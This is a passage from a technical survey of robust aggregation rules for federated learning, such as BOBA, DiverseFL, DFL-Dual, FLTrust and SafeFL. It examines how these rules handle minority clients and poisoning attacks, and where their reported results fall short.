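Bao and He tested BOBA on handwritten digits, on CIFAR-10 and on news articles in four topics. They sorted the training data by class, split it into shards and gave each client two shards, so most clients held two classes. There were 100 honest clients for each image dataset and 160 for the news articles. The trusted sample had 20 examples per class for the images and 30 for the news. These tests come from the 2022 version of the paper, which they revised for the AISTATS conference in 2024.

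To detect harm to single classes, they measured the maximum recall drop:

$$\mathrm{MRD} = \max_z \left( r_z^{\mathrm{avg}} - r_z \right),$$

where $r_z$ is the recall for class $z$ under the rule in question and $r_z^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the recall under plain averaging without attackers. They measured it in runs without attackers, although the server still defended against 16 (or, for the news, 60). In a separate set of runs, 15 attackers joined each image dataset and 54 joined the news. The attackers sent large random vectors, used inner product manipulation or used A Little Is Enough. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy across the three attacks, and all numbers are percentages averaged over ten runs.

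| Rule | MRD, digits | MRD, CIFAR-10 | MRD, news | Worst accuracy, digits | Worst accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Worst accuracy, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | – | 9.8 | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| Krum | 93.9 | 80.8 | 89.9 | 42.4 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| Median | 75.4 | 81.4 | 10.3 | 42.4 | 7.7 | 55.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.3 | 79.2 | 5.4 | 57.1 | 13.1 | 62.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.1 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 89.2 | 54.8 | 77.0 |
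| Multi-Krum with bucketing | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 88.8 | 24.3 | 9.3 |
| Geometric median | 6.1 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 76.2 |
| Rejection by own loss | 24.8 | 7.3 | 20.3 | 68.2 | 23.3 | 24.8 |
| Rejection by effect on the average | 26.9 | 14.7 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 40.8 |
| BOBA | 4.5 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 90.5 | 68.2 | 87.9 |

Recall for individual classes shows losses that overall accuracy hides. With no attackers, Multi-Krum's accuracy on the digits was 89.3%, only 1.4 points below plain averaging, but its recall for one digit fell by 20.1 points. With Krum, which uses a single client's update in each round, recall for one digit fell almost to zero.

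BOBA's advantage over the geometric median is small when there are no attackers. On the digits, its recall drop of 4.5 has a standard deviation of 5.1 across runs, which is too large to distinguish it from the geometric median's 6.1. Part of both figures is probably noise, since the measure takes the worst of ten classes and any two training runs differ slightly. The geometric median does well without attackers because it gives every client some weight. That is a weakness under attack, where its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 42.0% while BOBA's stays at 68.2%.

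Two loss-based rules use the same trusted data as BOBA. One scores a client by its own model, and the other by its effect on the average. On CIFAR-10, scoring by the client's own model reached 70.2% accuracy against random vectors but 23.3% against inner product manipulation, while scoring by the effect on the average reached 10.0% and 68.3%. The first rule probably failed against inner product manipulation because honest clients' updates point in different directions, so their mean becomes short as training advances. Even 20 times the reversed mean may then raise the loss less than the update of an honest client that trains on only two classes. Both rules also harmed individual classes when there was no attack, because they always remove $f$ clients.

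Bao and He also tried to improve the ordinary robust rules by mixing their output with an update computed from the trusted sample. Some of these mixtures did better than the rule alone, but none outperformed the best ordinary rule. BOBA's advantage therefore comes from how it uses the trusted data, not merely from having them. The comparison doesn't include FLTrust, so it doesn't directly test whether one reference per class is better than a single reference.

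The experiments give only limited evidence about minorities. All the classes were about equally common, and each image class had about 20 holders, just above the 16 attackers that the server allowed for. No test included a class with fewer holders than the number of attackers allowed for. The runs with attackers also measured only overall accuracy, so they don't show which classes account for the 2 points that BOBA lost on CIFAR-10 in the worst case.

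### What each stage contributes

In a smaller test on spam recognition, Bao and He removed one stage at a time. The test had three attackers and twelve honest clients, most of which held only spam or only ordinary email. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Variant | No attack | Random vectors | Inner product manipulation | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BOBA | 93.4 | 93.6 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
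| Subspace from trusted data only | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.5 | 85.1 |
| No share test | 93.4 | 57.5 | 39.4 | 93.4 |
| Every selection of clients tried | 93.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
| Trusted sample alone | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.2 |

If the server doesn't fit the subspace to the clients' updates, every projected update lies on the line through the two trusted references. The clients can then change only the balance between the two classes, and the model does hardly better than one trained on the 60 trusted emails alone. Without the share test, large updates along the subspace wreck the model. Trying every selection of clients takes 455 fits per round with three attackers present, and it improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points.

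The trusted sample can be smaller than in the main experiments. On CIFAR-10, five examples per class were enough, though one might be too few. A stricter share threshold reduced accuracy only slightly, except with extremely small samples, while a looser one made the model more vulnerable. Bao and He therefore recommend a fairly strict threshold. However, they judged its effect by overall accuracy, and a strict threshold is most likely to reject clients with noisy updates.

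BOBA also outperformed the strongest of the other rules under two kinds of attack when clients took several local steps on the digits.

### Minorities that the simplex leaves out

BOBA assumes that examples within a class are alike across clients. This assumption fails for many minorities, such as patients whose skin tone changes how a lesion looks in a photograph. Suppose the model in the running example has a third parameter that matters only for such patients. Seven clients send (1, 0, 0), two send (0, 1, 0), and the tenth, an honest client with unusual examples of the common class, sends (1, 0, 1). With $f=1$, the fitted line passes through the first two groups, and the tenth client's projection is (1, 0, 0). The client passes the share test and gets full weight, but the third parameter never changes because the projection sets the client's third coordinate to 0.

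This harm would be hard to notice, because the server would record every honest client as accepted. The harm comes from the same projection that made the attacker's (0, -1) harmless. A larger group of such clients could pull the fitted surface towards themselves, but the surface has only $c-1$ dimensions, so fewer would be left for the differences between classes.

A class that is missing from the trusted sample has a similar effect. If the tenth client holds a third class, unknown to the server, and sends the update (0, 0, 1), its projection is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The server then treats the update as an equal mixture of the two known classes, and the model learns nothing about the third.

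Bao and He point out that the mixture formula also holds if $z$ stands for a hidden group instead of a class. The server could therefore give each combination of class and group its own corner, so ten classes and two groups would need 20 corners. Each combination would need more than $f$ holders, and attackers would have 19 directions to exploit instead of nine. The server would also need trusted examples sorted by group. Without them, it could still fit a subspace with more dimensions, but it would have no corners from which to estimate shares. The spam experiment shows how much protection the server would lose without corners.

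*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* deals with label skew at the clients instead. It attributes inconsistent updates to local training that overemphasises each client's common classes, and changes the loss that clients minimise. This could make an honest client with a few examples of most classes look less unusual, but it can't do the same for a client that holds only one class, because weighting doesn't supply examples of the missing classes.

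## Can each client be judged against a sample of its own data?

BOBA's class references protect a client that holds a rare class, but not one with unusual examples of a common class. Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data Distribution*, aimed to keep both kinds of client by giving every client its own reference. Their method, DiverseFL, checks whether a client's update agrees with a small sample of that client's data, without involving the other clients.

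### How DiverseFL works

Before training, each client draws a random sample of its records, encrypts it and sends it to an enclave on the server. An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the server's operator can't read. The hardware lets clients verify which program runs inside the enclave, so they can confirm that the program uses their records only to compute references and never passes them on.

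In each round, the enclave starts from the current model and trains on client $i$'s sample for as many steps as the client takes. This gives a reference update $\tilde\Delta_i$ for that client alone. The server accepts the client's update $\Delta_i$ if

$$\langle \tilde\Delta_i, \Delta_i\rangle > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5 < \frac{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}{\lVert\tilde\Delta_i\rVert} < 2 .$$

The server accepts an update only if it points within 90 degrees of its reference and is between half and twice the reference's length. It then takes the plain average of the accepted updates.

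In the ten-client example, the reference for a minority client is close to (0, 1), because the enclave computes it from that client's own rare-class records. The client's update, (0, 1), passes both tests and counts in full, no matter how few clients hold similar data. If the attacker has submitted a genuine sample of either class, its update, (0, -1), fails the direction test, and the model moves by the mean of the honest updates, (0.78, 0.22).

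DiverseFL also keeps the client with unusual examples of the common class. BOBA accepted this client but prevented it from changing the third parameter. The client's update is (1, 0, 1) and its reference is close to that, so DiverseFL keeps the update and the third parameter can change.

### Experiments with sorted data

Prakash and colleagues used 23 clients, five of them attackers. They sorted the training images by class, cut them into 23 parts and gave each client one part. Each digit has only enough images to fill two or three parts, so if the parts are equal, at most four clients hold any one digit. BOBA's guarantee excludes cases like this, where a digit has fewer holders than there are attackers.

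In the simplest test, each client submitted 30 images of handwritten digits, about 1% of its data. DiverseFL almost matched an oracle that is given the attackers' identities and averages only the honest updates. This held without an attack and when attackers sent random vectors, sent the same value for every parameter, reversed their updates or flipped their labels. Taking the median of the updates did poorly even when every client was honest.

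With neural networks, raising the sample from 1% to 3% of each client's data made no significant difference on the digits, a slight difference on CIFAR-10 and a noticeable one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, a 1% sample is about 22 images for the roughly four classes that each client held.

The results are curves of overall accuracy, but they are more informative about minorities than most such curves. The ten classes are equally common, so losing one entirely would lower overall accuracy by about ten points, leaving a clear gap between DiverseFL and the oracle. A smaller fall in one class's recall could still go unnoticed.

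Prakash and colleagues also recorded the test values over 1,000 rounds of a label-flipping attack. For the ten honest clients they plotted, the inner product was positive in every round and the ratio of lengths stayed near 1. For two attackers, the inner product was positive in only one round each, and for a third, in only three.

This is far better than the result for Zeno++, which rejected about half of the honest updates with a similar test of direction. The sorted data may explain part of the difference. A client with only one digit pulls the model strongly towards that digit in every round, so a few images are enough to show the direction. If a client's data resemble the whole federation's, its gradient shrinks as the model improves, and noise in a small sample may determine the sign of the inner product. DiverseFL might then reject ordinary clients more often than unusual ones, which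 tests on sorted data can't show.

In a separate experiment, attackers tried to plant backdoors, for example by teaching the model to label the digit 3 as a 4. DiverseFL blocked them, while plain averaging did not. However, the attackers multiplied their updates by seven, so those updates would usually fail the length test whatever their direction. Every client with images of the targeted class was also an attacker, so the experiment did not test whether DiverseFL would wrongly reject an honest client with such images.

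### A convergence theorem that guarantees nothing

Prakash and colleagues adapted FLTrust's convergence theorem to separate references. The bound has the same form, but its last term, the error that remains after many rounds, is now

$$\frac{\alpha(2+\epsilon_3)(4\Gamma_1+\zeta_{\max})}{\rho} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\epsilon_3$ is the largest permitted ratio of lengths, $\Gamma_1$ is a sampling error, and $\zeta_{\max}$ bounds how far any client's gradient can be from the mean. The $\zeta_{\max}$ term improves on FLTrust's theorem by allowing clients' data to differ.

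But the adapted proof keeps the original's flaw. With $\epsilon_3=2$ and no sampling error, the factor by which the distance to the optimum should shrink in each round is

$$1-\rho = \frac{3\mu}{2L}+\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} .$$

This is 1.15 when $\mu/L=0.1$ and exceeds 1 for every possible value of $\mu/L$. Repeating the proof with another learning rate gives at least $1+2.5\alpha L$. The bound therefore grows every round, and the evidence for DiverseFL is experimental.

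### What if the attacker chooses the sample?

The sample comes from the client under suspicion, so passing the test shows only that the client's update is consistent with its sample, not that its data is honest. The table shows what one attacker can do in the ten-client example.

| Attacker's sample | Reference | Attacker sends | Accepted? | Model moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, rare class | (0, 1) | (0, -1) | no | (0.78, 0.22) |
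| Genuine, common class | (1, 0) | (0, -1) | no | (0.78, 0.22) |
| Rare class, wrong labels | (0, -1) | (0, -1) | yes | (0.70, 0.10) |
| Genuine, common class | (1, 0) | (0.01, -1.99) | yes | (0.70, 0.00) |

In the third row, the attacker poisons its data before it draws the sample. Its update then matches its reference exactly, so the server does no better than plain averaging. The length test gives little protection here, because it compares the update with a reference that the attacker has influenced. Records that the model gets badly wrong tend to produce long updates, so a mislabelled sample can raise the limit.

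The label-flipping experiment did not cover this case, because its attackers flipped the labels in the batches they trained on but not in their samples. If the samples had carried the same false labels, the updates and references would have agreed, instead of pointing in opposite directions in nearly every round. The paper's latest version, retitled *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, describes the clients it excludes as faulty. That description suits the method better, because a hospital whose software breaks during training has a sound sample from before the fault, while an attacker's sample may be false from the start.

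With a poisoned sample, the earlier argument about two indistinguishable worlds applies again. In world B, the client that sends (0, -1) is honest and holds a second rare class, so its reference is also (0, -1). The updates and references can be the same in both worlds, so no rule that uses only these can identify the honest client. The server could identify it only by examining the records themselves.

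Prakash and colleagues therefore propose screening the samples before training starts. In their example, hospitals collaborate on cancer research under the US National Institutes of Health, whose experts look for corrupted samples. A small pre-trained model inside the enclave could check the labels first, and existing methods for detecting adversarial examples could automate more of the screening.

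Screening moves the risk of false rejection to an earlier stage. To motivate DiverseFL, Prakash and colleagues describe hobbyists whose photographs of an uncommon bird would improve a model for identifying species. A pre-trained model would probably flag their labels as wrong if its training data did not include that species. An expert might do better but would have to see the records, and clients are promised that their records will not leave the enclave.

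Even perfect screening would not stop the attack in the table's last row. The attacker submits genuine common-class records, then sends an update that is almost at right angles to its reference and almost twice as long. That one update cancels the contribution of both minority clients. A stricter limit on the angle would reduce the damage but would also reject more of the honest clients with noisy samples.

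### The cost of an enclave and a sample

Clients must trust the processor's manufacturer and the enclave's program instead of the server's operator. In the first version of DiverseFL, the enclave protects the records but sends the reference updates to the server. Those updates are computed from the same few records in every round, and known attacks can reconstruct training data from gradients. In the later version, the enclave also combines the clients' updates, so the operator doesn't see them individually. This gives the privacy of secure aggregation while still allowing each client to be checked.

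The computation was manageable in the experiments, where one enclave could compute references for several tens of clients in the time a client took to train on one batch. But the clients were Raspberry Pi 3s, which are slow single-board computers, and faster clients would leave the enclave less time.

Small clients have to give up the largest share of their data, because each reference needs a certain number of records rather than a certain percentage. The Swiss hospital in Malkani's heart data had 30 training patients. A 3% sample would be one patient, which is hardly enough to compute a direction, while the 30 records used in the simplest digit test would be the hospital's whole training set. The method therefore suits a large client with rare data better than a small one.

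### Each client as its own reference

In decentralised federated learning, clients exchange models with their neighbours instead of sending them to a server. A client can trust its own data without an enclave and without showing them to anyone, so it can use the data, or the model it trained on them, to judge its neighbours.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) built DFL-Dual on this idea in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-Domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*. A client measures the distance between each pair of models in its neighbourhood. It also generates a set of artificial examples that would explain each model's latest change, and measures the distance between each pair of sets. The distance between two clients is a weighted sum of these two measurements.

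The client then chooses its partners in two stages:

1. For each client $j$ in the neighbourhood, it splits the others into two groups by their distance from $j$. It keeps the group whose models have the higher average cosine with its own model. The sum of $j$'s distances to that group, divided by the same sum for the client itself, is $j$'s divergence rate, up to a cap.
2. It splits the whole neighbourhood into two groups by divergence rate, and averages the models in the group with the higher average cosine.

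Suppose all ten clients in the running example are neighbours, their models differ in the same way as their updates, and the artificial examples give the same order of distances. A minority client keeps the other minority client as its closest partner, so its sum of distances is almost zero. Relative to that sum, the rates of the majority clients and the attacker are so large that they reach the cap. The second stage puts both in the same group, and the minority client rejects the honest majority along with the attacker.

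The majority clients reject the minority clients in the same way. The federation splits, with seven clients moving by (1, 0) and two by (0, 1), and no client's model learns both classes. This may suit a clinic that only sees the rare disease, but a clinic that must also recognise the common one would have no reason to take part.

### What the tests of DFL-Dual measured

Sun and colleagues used networks of ten clients, with six attackers by default. Their baselines included DFLTrust, which adapts FLTrust by using each client's own model as the reference, and IOS, which repeatedly discards the model furthest from the neighbourhood's average. The table gives average accuracy in percent for convolutional networks. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 95.4% on the digits and 50.0% on CIFAR-10.

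| Rule | Digits, flipped labels | Digits, Krum attack | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, Krum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 26.1 | 71.1 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| DFLTrust | 18.3 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 36.5 | 30.4 | 25.1 | 10.0 |
| IOS | 0.2 | 77.1 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| DFL-Dual | 96.6 | 96.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |

A client's own model was not enough as a reference, since DFLTrust never beat plain averaging here. With a simpler model, its accuracy on the digits under flipped labels was 1.1%, compared with about 10% for guessing, so the clients had learned the attackers' labels. This probably happened because a client's model already contains whatever it accepted from its neighbours in earlier rounds, and once that includes poison, the attackers look trustworthy.

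The comparison with the client's own model still contributed to DFL-Dual's success. When Sun and colleagues instead chose the group with the smaller average distance, a backdoor planted with the Scaling attack worked on 95.2% of the targeted digits, compared with 0.5% for the full method. Without the artificial examples, a backdoor planted with the A Little Is Enough attack worked on 95.8% of the targeted digits.

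It is less clear how individual honest clients fared. Without attackers, DFL-Dual did about as well as plain averaging, which suggests that it didn't split the federation harmfully on these data. But each client probably had some examples of every class, because the experimenters spread part of each class over all the clients. The baselines also don't include a client that trains alone, which would be immune to every attack in the study. For the test with eight malicious clients out of ten, Sun and colleagues report only how often a backdoor worked. The low rate doesn't show that the two honest clients helped each other, since clients training alone would resist the backdoor too.

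Sun and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack and found that DFL-Dual's performance remained stable. However, the attack as the paper defines it minimises the cosine between the malicious model and the average honest one, whereas an attacker trying to look trustworthy would want to maximise it.

### Can a minority client keep the majority?

Later work still mostly compares neighbours. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) calls filtering by similarity the dominant approach in decentralised defence, and reduces the amount of data clients download by letting them screen compressed models before fetching full ones. *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) combines filters for distance, similarity and behaviour over time, and gives no weight to a model that passes only the similarity filter. *FedSharp* (2026), which deals with noisy communication links,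 still lists as a complication that unusual honest updates resemble malicious ones.

Some of these rules can let a minority client accept the majority. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) proposes BALANCE, in which a client accepts models that are close enough to its own. In the ten-client example, a minority client is 1.41 from the majority and 2 from the attacker. With a limit of 1.5, it accepts all the honest clients and no attacker, and if it averages them equally, it moves by (0.78, 0.22). With a limit of 1.2, it accepts only the other minority client.

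The majority clients have a harder task, because the minority and the attacker are both 1.41 away from them, so they must accept both or neither. *FedSharp* describes Basil and Bristle as methods that judge models by their performance. They would have the same problem if each client measured performance on its own data. A small step along (0, 1) or (0, -1) does not change a majority client's loss, but one of these steps lowers a minority client's loss and the other raises it. Only the clients that hold the rare class have the data to recognise an attack on it, and they cannot prove this to the rest.

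## Where does the trusted sample come from, and what if it misses a group?

If only data from a rare class can expose an attack on that class, the server needs trusted examples of the class to protect it. In experiments, researchers usually draw the trusted sample from the same benchmark as the clients' data. A real server couldn't do this, because it has no access to the clients' data.

### Possible sources

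One source is manual labelling. Cao and colleagues suggest that a company training a digit recogniser could hire people to label some digits, and that 100 examples are usually affordable. Collecting a sample is harder for a rare disease, because someone has to find a case and then pay a specialist to confirm it.

A company can also collect trusted data from its employees. According to Cao and colleagues, Google had its staff type on its Gboard keyboard to create trusted data for next-word prediction. Such a sample represents the staff, who may differ from the users. Suppose speakers of a dialect make up 1% of users but only 0.1% of employees. A random sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of including none of them, and a random sample of 100 employees has a 90% chance.

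The institution coordinating a federation may already own suitable data. A hospital, for example, could use its own patients' records, whose origin it knows, but they would include no cases of diseases it doesn't treat. Another source is public data. Molodtsov and colleagues used 100 public recordings to check clients with private electrocardiograms. Clients can also consent to share samples, as in DiverseFL. These samples cover minorities best, but some of them come from attackers. The server can also generate synthetic data, but these can only reflect what some model has already learned.

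### Random and balanced samples

A random sample of $n$ records misses a group that makes up a share $s$ of the population with probability $(1-s)^n$. For a 1% group, this probability falls from 37% with 100 records to 0.7% with 500. To reduce the probability to 5%, the server needs 299 records for a 1% group and 2,995 for a 0.1% group. The risk of missing at least one group grows with the number of small groups. If ten groups each make up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 records misses 3.7 of them on average and almost certainly at least one.

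A single record may not be enough, since it gives only a noisy idea of what the group's data look like. Bao and He found that BOBA worked on CIFAR-10 with five examples per class. A random sample would need about 900 records to have a 95% chance of including at least five from a class that makes up 1% of the data. A balanced sample with five records from each of ten classes would need only 50.

A larger random sample doesn't help under FLTrust, which penalises a small group twice even if the sample represents it perfectly. Including more of the group's data does help. If the group makes up a share $s$ of the honest clients and a share $r$ of the trusted sample, and its updates are at right angles to everyone else's, its total weight is

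$$\frac{sr}{sr+(1-s)(1-r)} .$$

For a group with 1% of the clients, this gives the following weights:

| Group's share of the trusted sample | Group's weight in the model update |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1% |

The group gets its full 1% only if the sample contains as much of its data as of everyone else's.

To balance a sample, someone must know which groups exist and which records belong to them. For classes this is usually easy, because the designer of a classifier has to list the possible answers before training. Groups within a class are harder to identify, because a label such as "melanoma" doesn't record the patient's skin tone or the type of camera, and the designer may not know that either matters. The server could ask the clients which groups they serve, but an attacker could then claim to serve a group that doesn't exist.

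Random sampling can pick up groups nobody has thought of, so a server could combine the two methods by taking a fixed number of records from each known group and drawing the rest at random. If an unknown group turned up in the random part, someone would still have to recognise it as a group before the server could give it more weight.

### How FLTrust responds to size and bias

Cao and colleagues tested trusted samples of 50 to 500 handwritten digits. The default of 100 was enough to withstand the attacks, and larger samples reduced the error only slightly. This test can't show how many examples a rare group needs, because the ten digits are about equally common. Even a random sample of 50 includes all ten about 95% of the time.

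They also tested biased samples of 100 examples, drawing a growing share from one class and dividing the rest evenly among the others. An unbiased sample has a share of 0.1. The table shows the error rates for CIFAR-10 and for digits distributed unevenly across clients.

| Share from one class | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
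| CIFAR-10, adaptive attack | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Digits, no attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Digits, adaptive attack | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An error of 0.90 is no better than guessing among ten classes. Cao and colleagues conclude that FLTrust works as long as the sample doesn't differ too much from the clients' data. A share of 0.4 did little harm on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the error under the adaptive attack by 7 points. At 0.6, the model was almost as good as before without an attack, but the adaptive attack raised its error to 0.68. A server operator who tested a biased sample only with honest clients would therefore miss this weakness.

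At a share of 0.8, the sample has only about two images from each of the other nine classes. The failure could come from the imbalance or from the small number of images, so a larger sample with the same bias might do better.

These error rates are averages over all classes, so they could hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. The test also doesn't include the most likely fault in a real sample, which is missing one small group while covering the others well.

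### A detector trained on public data

*Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses public data to teach the server what a normal update looks like. The server trains the task's model on the public dataset and saves the parameters after every step. It then trains a variational autoencoder on a random selection of these parameters. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a short code, then reconstructs the input from it. The reconstruction is accurate for inputs similar to the training data and poor for others.

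During federated training, the server runs each client's update through the autoencoder and measures the reconstruction error. It excludes every client whose error is above the mean for that round and averages the remaining updates, weighted by the size of each client's dataset.

Li and colleagues selected 100 clients per round, of which 20 to 50 were attackers. The detector's F1 scores were 0.97 or higher when attackers added noise or reversed their updates. Against backdoors, they were 1.00 on handwritten digits, 0.93 on tweets and 0.87 on handwriting from many writers. If F1 was computed with attackers as the positive class, and the detector caught every attacker in a round with 30, a score of 0.87 means that it also excluded about nine of the 70 honest clients. Li and colleagues don't say how many of its mistakes were missed attackers and how many were excluded honest clients.

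The "public" data were the test portions of the same benchmarks, so they matched the clients' data as well as any public dataset could. If the public data came from elsewhere, more honest updates might look unfamiliar. A client with only one class might also look unfamiliar, even if the public dataset contains that class, because the server trains on all the classes together. The detector still worked on the digits, where most clients held only two classes, but every honest client there was about equally unusual.

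The threshold creates a problem for minorities that doesn't depend on the dataset. Unless all the errors in a round are equal, at least one is above the mean, so the server excludes at least one client. Suppose 68 honest clients have an error of 1 and two minority clients have an error of 2. If 30 attackers with an error of 10 join, the mean is 3.7, and the server keeps all the honest clients. If nobody attacks, the mean is 1.03, and the server excludes both minority clients. Li and colleagues report that accuracy barely fell in tests without attackers, but excluding two clients out of 70 would hardly change overall accuracy.

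They argue that a threshold recomputed each round is hard for attackers to anticipate. But one attacker could send an update so extreme that it raised the mean above the errors of all the other attackers, who would then pass.

### SafeFL's synthetic data

Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, avoid collecting data by generating them from the history of the shared model. Their method, SafeFL, has three stages:

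1. For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server groups the clients' models with k-means clustering, averages the largest cluster and saves each resulting global model.
2. It generates 100 synthetic examples that would have produced the same history. If $w^k$ is the saved model from round $k$, it looks for inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ that minimise $\lVert \hat w - w^{k+15} \rVert^2$, where $\hat w$ is the result of training $w^k$ on $(X,Y)$ for 15 steps. It repeats this for thousands of randomly chosen starting rounds.
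3. In every later round, it computes the loss of each client's model on the synthetic examples and uses the losses to decide whom to exclude.

In the SafeFL-CL variant, the server clusters the clients by loss and keeps the largest cluster. In SafeFL-ML, it keeps the clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses.

The experiments covered five image datasets, and by default 30% of the clients were attackers. The false positives and false negatives reported in the paper are consistent with its accuracy figures only if the two have been swapped relative to their definitions. The table swaps them back and shows the CIFAR-10 results, averaged over all rounds.

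| | No attack | Trim | Scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust, honest clients excluded | 18% | 15% | 18% | 27% |
| FLTrust, attackers accepted | – | 16% | 41% | 37% |
| SafeFL-CL, honest clients excluded | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| SafeFL-CL, attackers accepted | – | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Without attackers, FLTrust excluded 11% to 25% of honest clients on the five datasets, and SafeFL-CL excluded at most 2%. These figures measure false rejections directly, which most papers on trusted data don't do. But they are averages over clients and rounds, so they don't show whether the same clients were excluded repeatedly. When each client held only three classes, SafeFL-CL still classified 92% to 99% of clients correctly under the six main attacks, compared with 70% to 85% for FLTrust.

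The results for SafeFL-ML are less credible. A rule that accepts half of the clients must exclude at least 20 of the 70 honest ones when there are 30 attackers, so it can't classify more than 80% of clients correctly, but the paper reports 89% or more on CIFAR-10. Without attackers, the limit is about 50%, but the paper reports 94%. The experiments must have used a different rule or a different way of counting.

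SafeFL's first stage makes it likely to miss a minority. In the ten-client example, if k-means forms three clusters, the largest contains the seven majority clients. The saved models move only in the direction (1, 0), so synthetic data that reproduce their history contain nothing about the rare class. In later rounds, the two minority clients' models and the attacker's have the same loss on these data, and the server excludes all three. If k-means forms two clusters, the best split groups the attacker with the majority and puts the minority clients in a separate cluster. The synthetic data would then be slightly biased against the rare class.

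Dou and colleagues note that the synthetic data need not resemble the clients' data, as long as honest and malicious models perform differently on them. This condition held in their experiments, where no CIFAR-10 class was much rarer than the others. It fails here because performance on the data differs between common and uncommon clients rather than between honest and malicious ones.

Dou and colleagues also tested whether the synthetic data make the model unfair. Demographic parity compares how often the model gives each answer to different groups, and equalized odds makes the same comparison among examples with the same true label. Lower scores are better on both measures. When each client held three classes and nobody attacked, plain averaging scored 0.57 for demographic parity and 0.79 for equalized odds, while SafeFL-CL scored 0.56 and 0.78. They conclude that SafeFL adds no bias.

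This test provides almost no evidence about minorities. CIFAR-10 has no demographic information, so the test uses odd-numbered and even-numbered classes as its two groups. Equalized odds, as usually defined, compares images with the same true label across groups, which is impossible here because each label belongs to only one group. Demographic parity would penalise even a perfect model, because it would predict different classes for the two groups. The second test is described as extremely uneven, but its setting is an even split under the paper's own definition.

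### The objection that a server can't have such data

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) object in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Rules?* that a server can rarely know how clients' data are distributed, and that holding such data conflicts with privacy. Minghong Fang was also one of FLTrust's two lead authors. Dou and colleagues, again including Fang, also raise the first objection and call FLTrust's need for representative data unrealistic.

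Cao and colleagues state explicitly that the trusted sample need not be representative, and their tests show that FLTrust tolerates moderate bias in it. BOBA needs examples of each class but doesn't need to know how common the classes are. This answers much of the objection for classes the designer has listed, but the server still can't collect examples of a group it doesn't know about.

The trusted sample need not compromise clients' privacy, because it can be built without their data. Employees and paid volunteers can agree to provide theirs, and Li and colleagues argue that developers need a public dataset anyway to design the model. This is convincing for digits or everyday typing, but privacy is hardest to protect for the groups that most need to be in the sample. For a rare disease, the only patients may be those of one or two participating hospitals, and a few records may be enough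 to identify them.

Synthetic data reduce this problem but don't remove it. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that storing many global models and generating data from them could expose information about clients. They suggest that clients add random noise to their models before sending them. At the highest noise level they tested on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of plain averaging without attackers fell from 85% to 70%. SafeFL-CL excluded 11% of honest clients at that level, compared with none when no noise was added.

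### When the trusted sample is poisoned

Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if the trusted sample is poisoned. This could happen if the server's operator takes it from the internet or an insider tampers with it. They recommend that the operator itself collect the data, which costs little because the sample is small.

An insider also needs to change only a few records to corrupt a small sample, especially for a rare class. Suppose the server in the ten-client example has a balanced sample, but an insider has mislabeled the rare-class records in a way that reverses their effect. The reference then points along (1, -1). The minority clients get a trust score of zero, while the attacker gets the same score as a majority client and an eighth of the total weight. The model moves by (0.875, -0.125), away from the rare class.

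If the sample contains only one record of a class, the insider can reverse the reference for that class by changing that record. With ten records of equal influence, the insider must change six. Honest mistakes can also reverse it. If a labeller mislabels one in ten rare records, a class with a single trusted record has a 10% chance of a reversed reference. With five records and independent mistakes, the chance falls to 0.9%. Several examples of each rare group therefore protect against both bad labels and noise.

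SafeFL generates its trusted data from early models, so attackers have no collected sample to tamper with, but they can influence those models. Dou and colleagues assume that most clients are honest and that honest clients tend to cluster together. With strong label skew, honest clients may instead form many small clusters. If 70 honest clients were split into ten groups of seven, 30 attackers sending identical updates could form the largest cluster, and the synthetic data would then support the attack.

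### Testing groups under secure aggregation

Most of these checks require the server to see each client's update, which secure aggregation hides. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) offers a compromise based on group testing, which laboratories use to screen many blood samples with few tests. The server puts the clients into overlapping groups and sees only the sum of the updates in each group. It tests each sum on a validation dataset and uses the pattern of results to infer which clients are probably malicious.

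Ten clients can form five groups of four, A to E, so that each client belongs to a different pair of groups. If there is one attacker and every test result is correct, exactly two groups fail, and only the attacker belongs to both. The server runs five tests instead of ten and can't calculate any single client's update from the five group sums.

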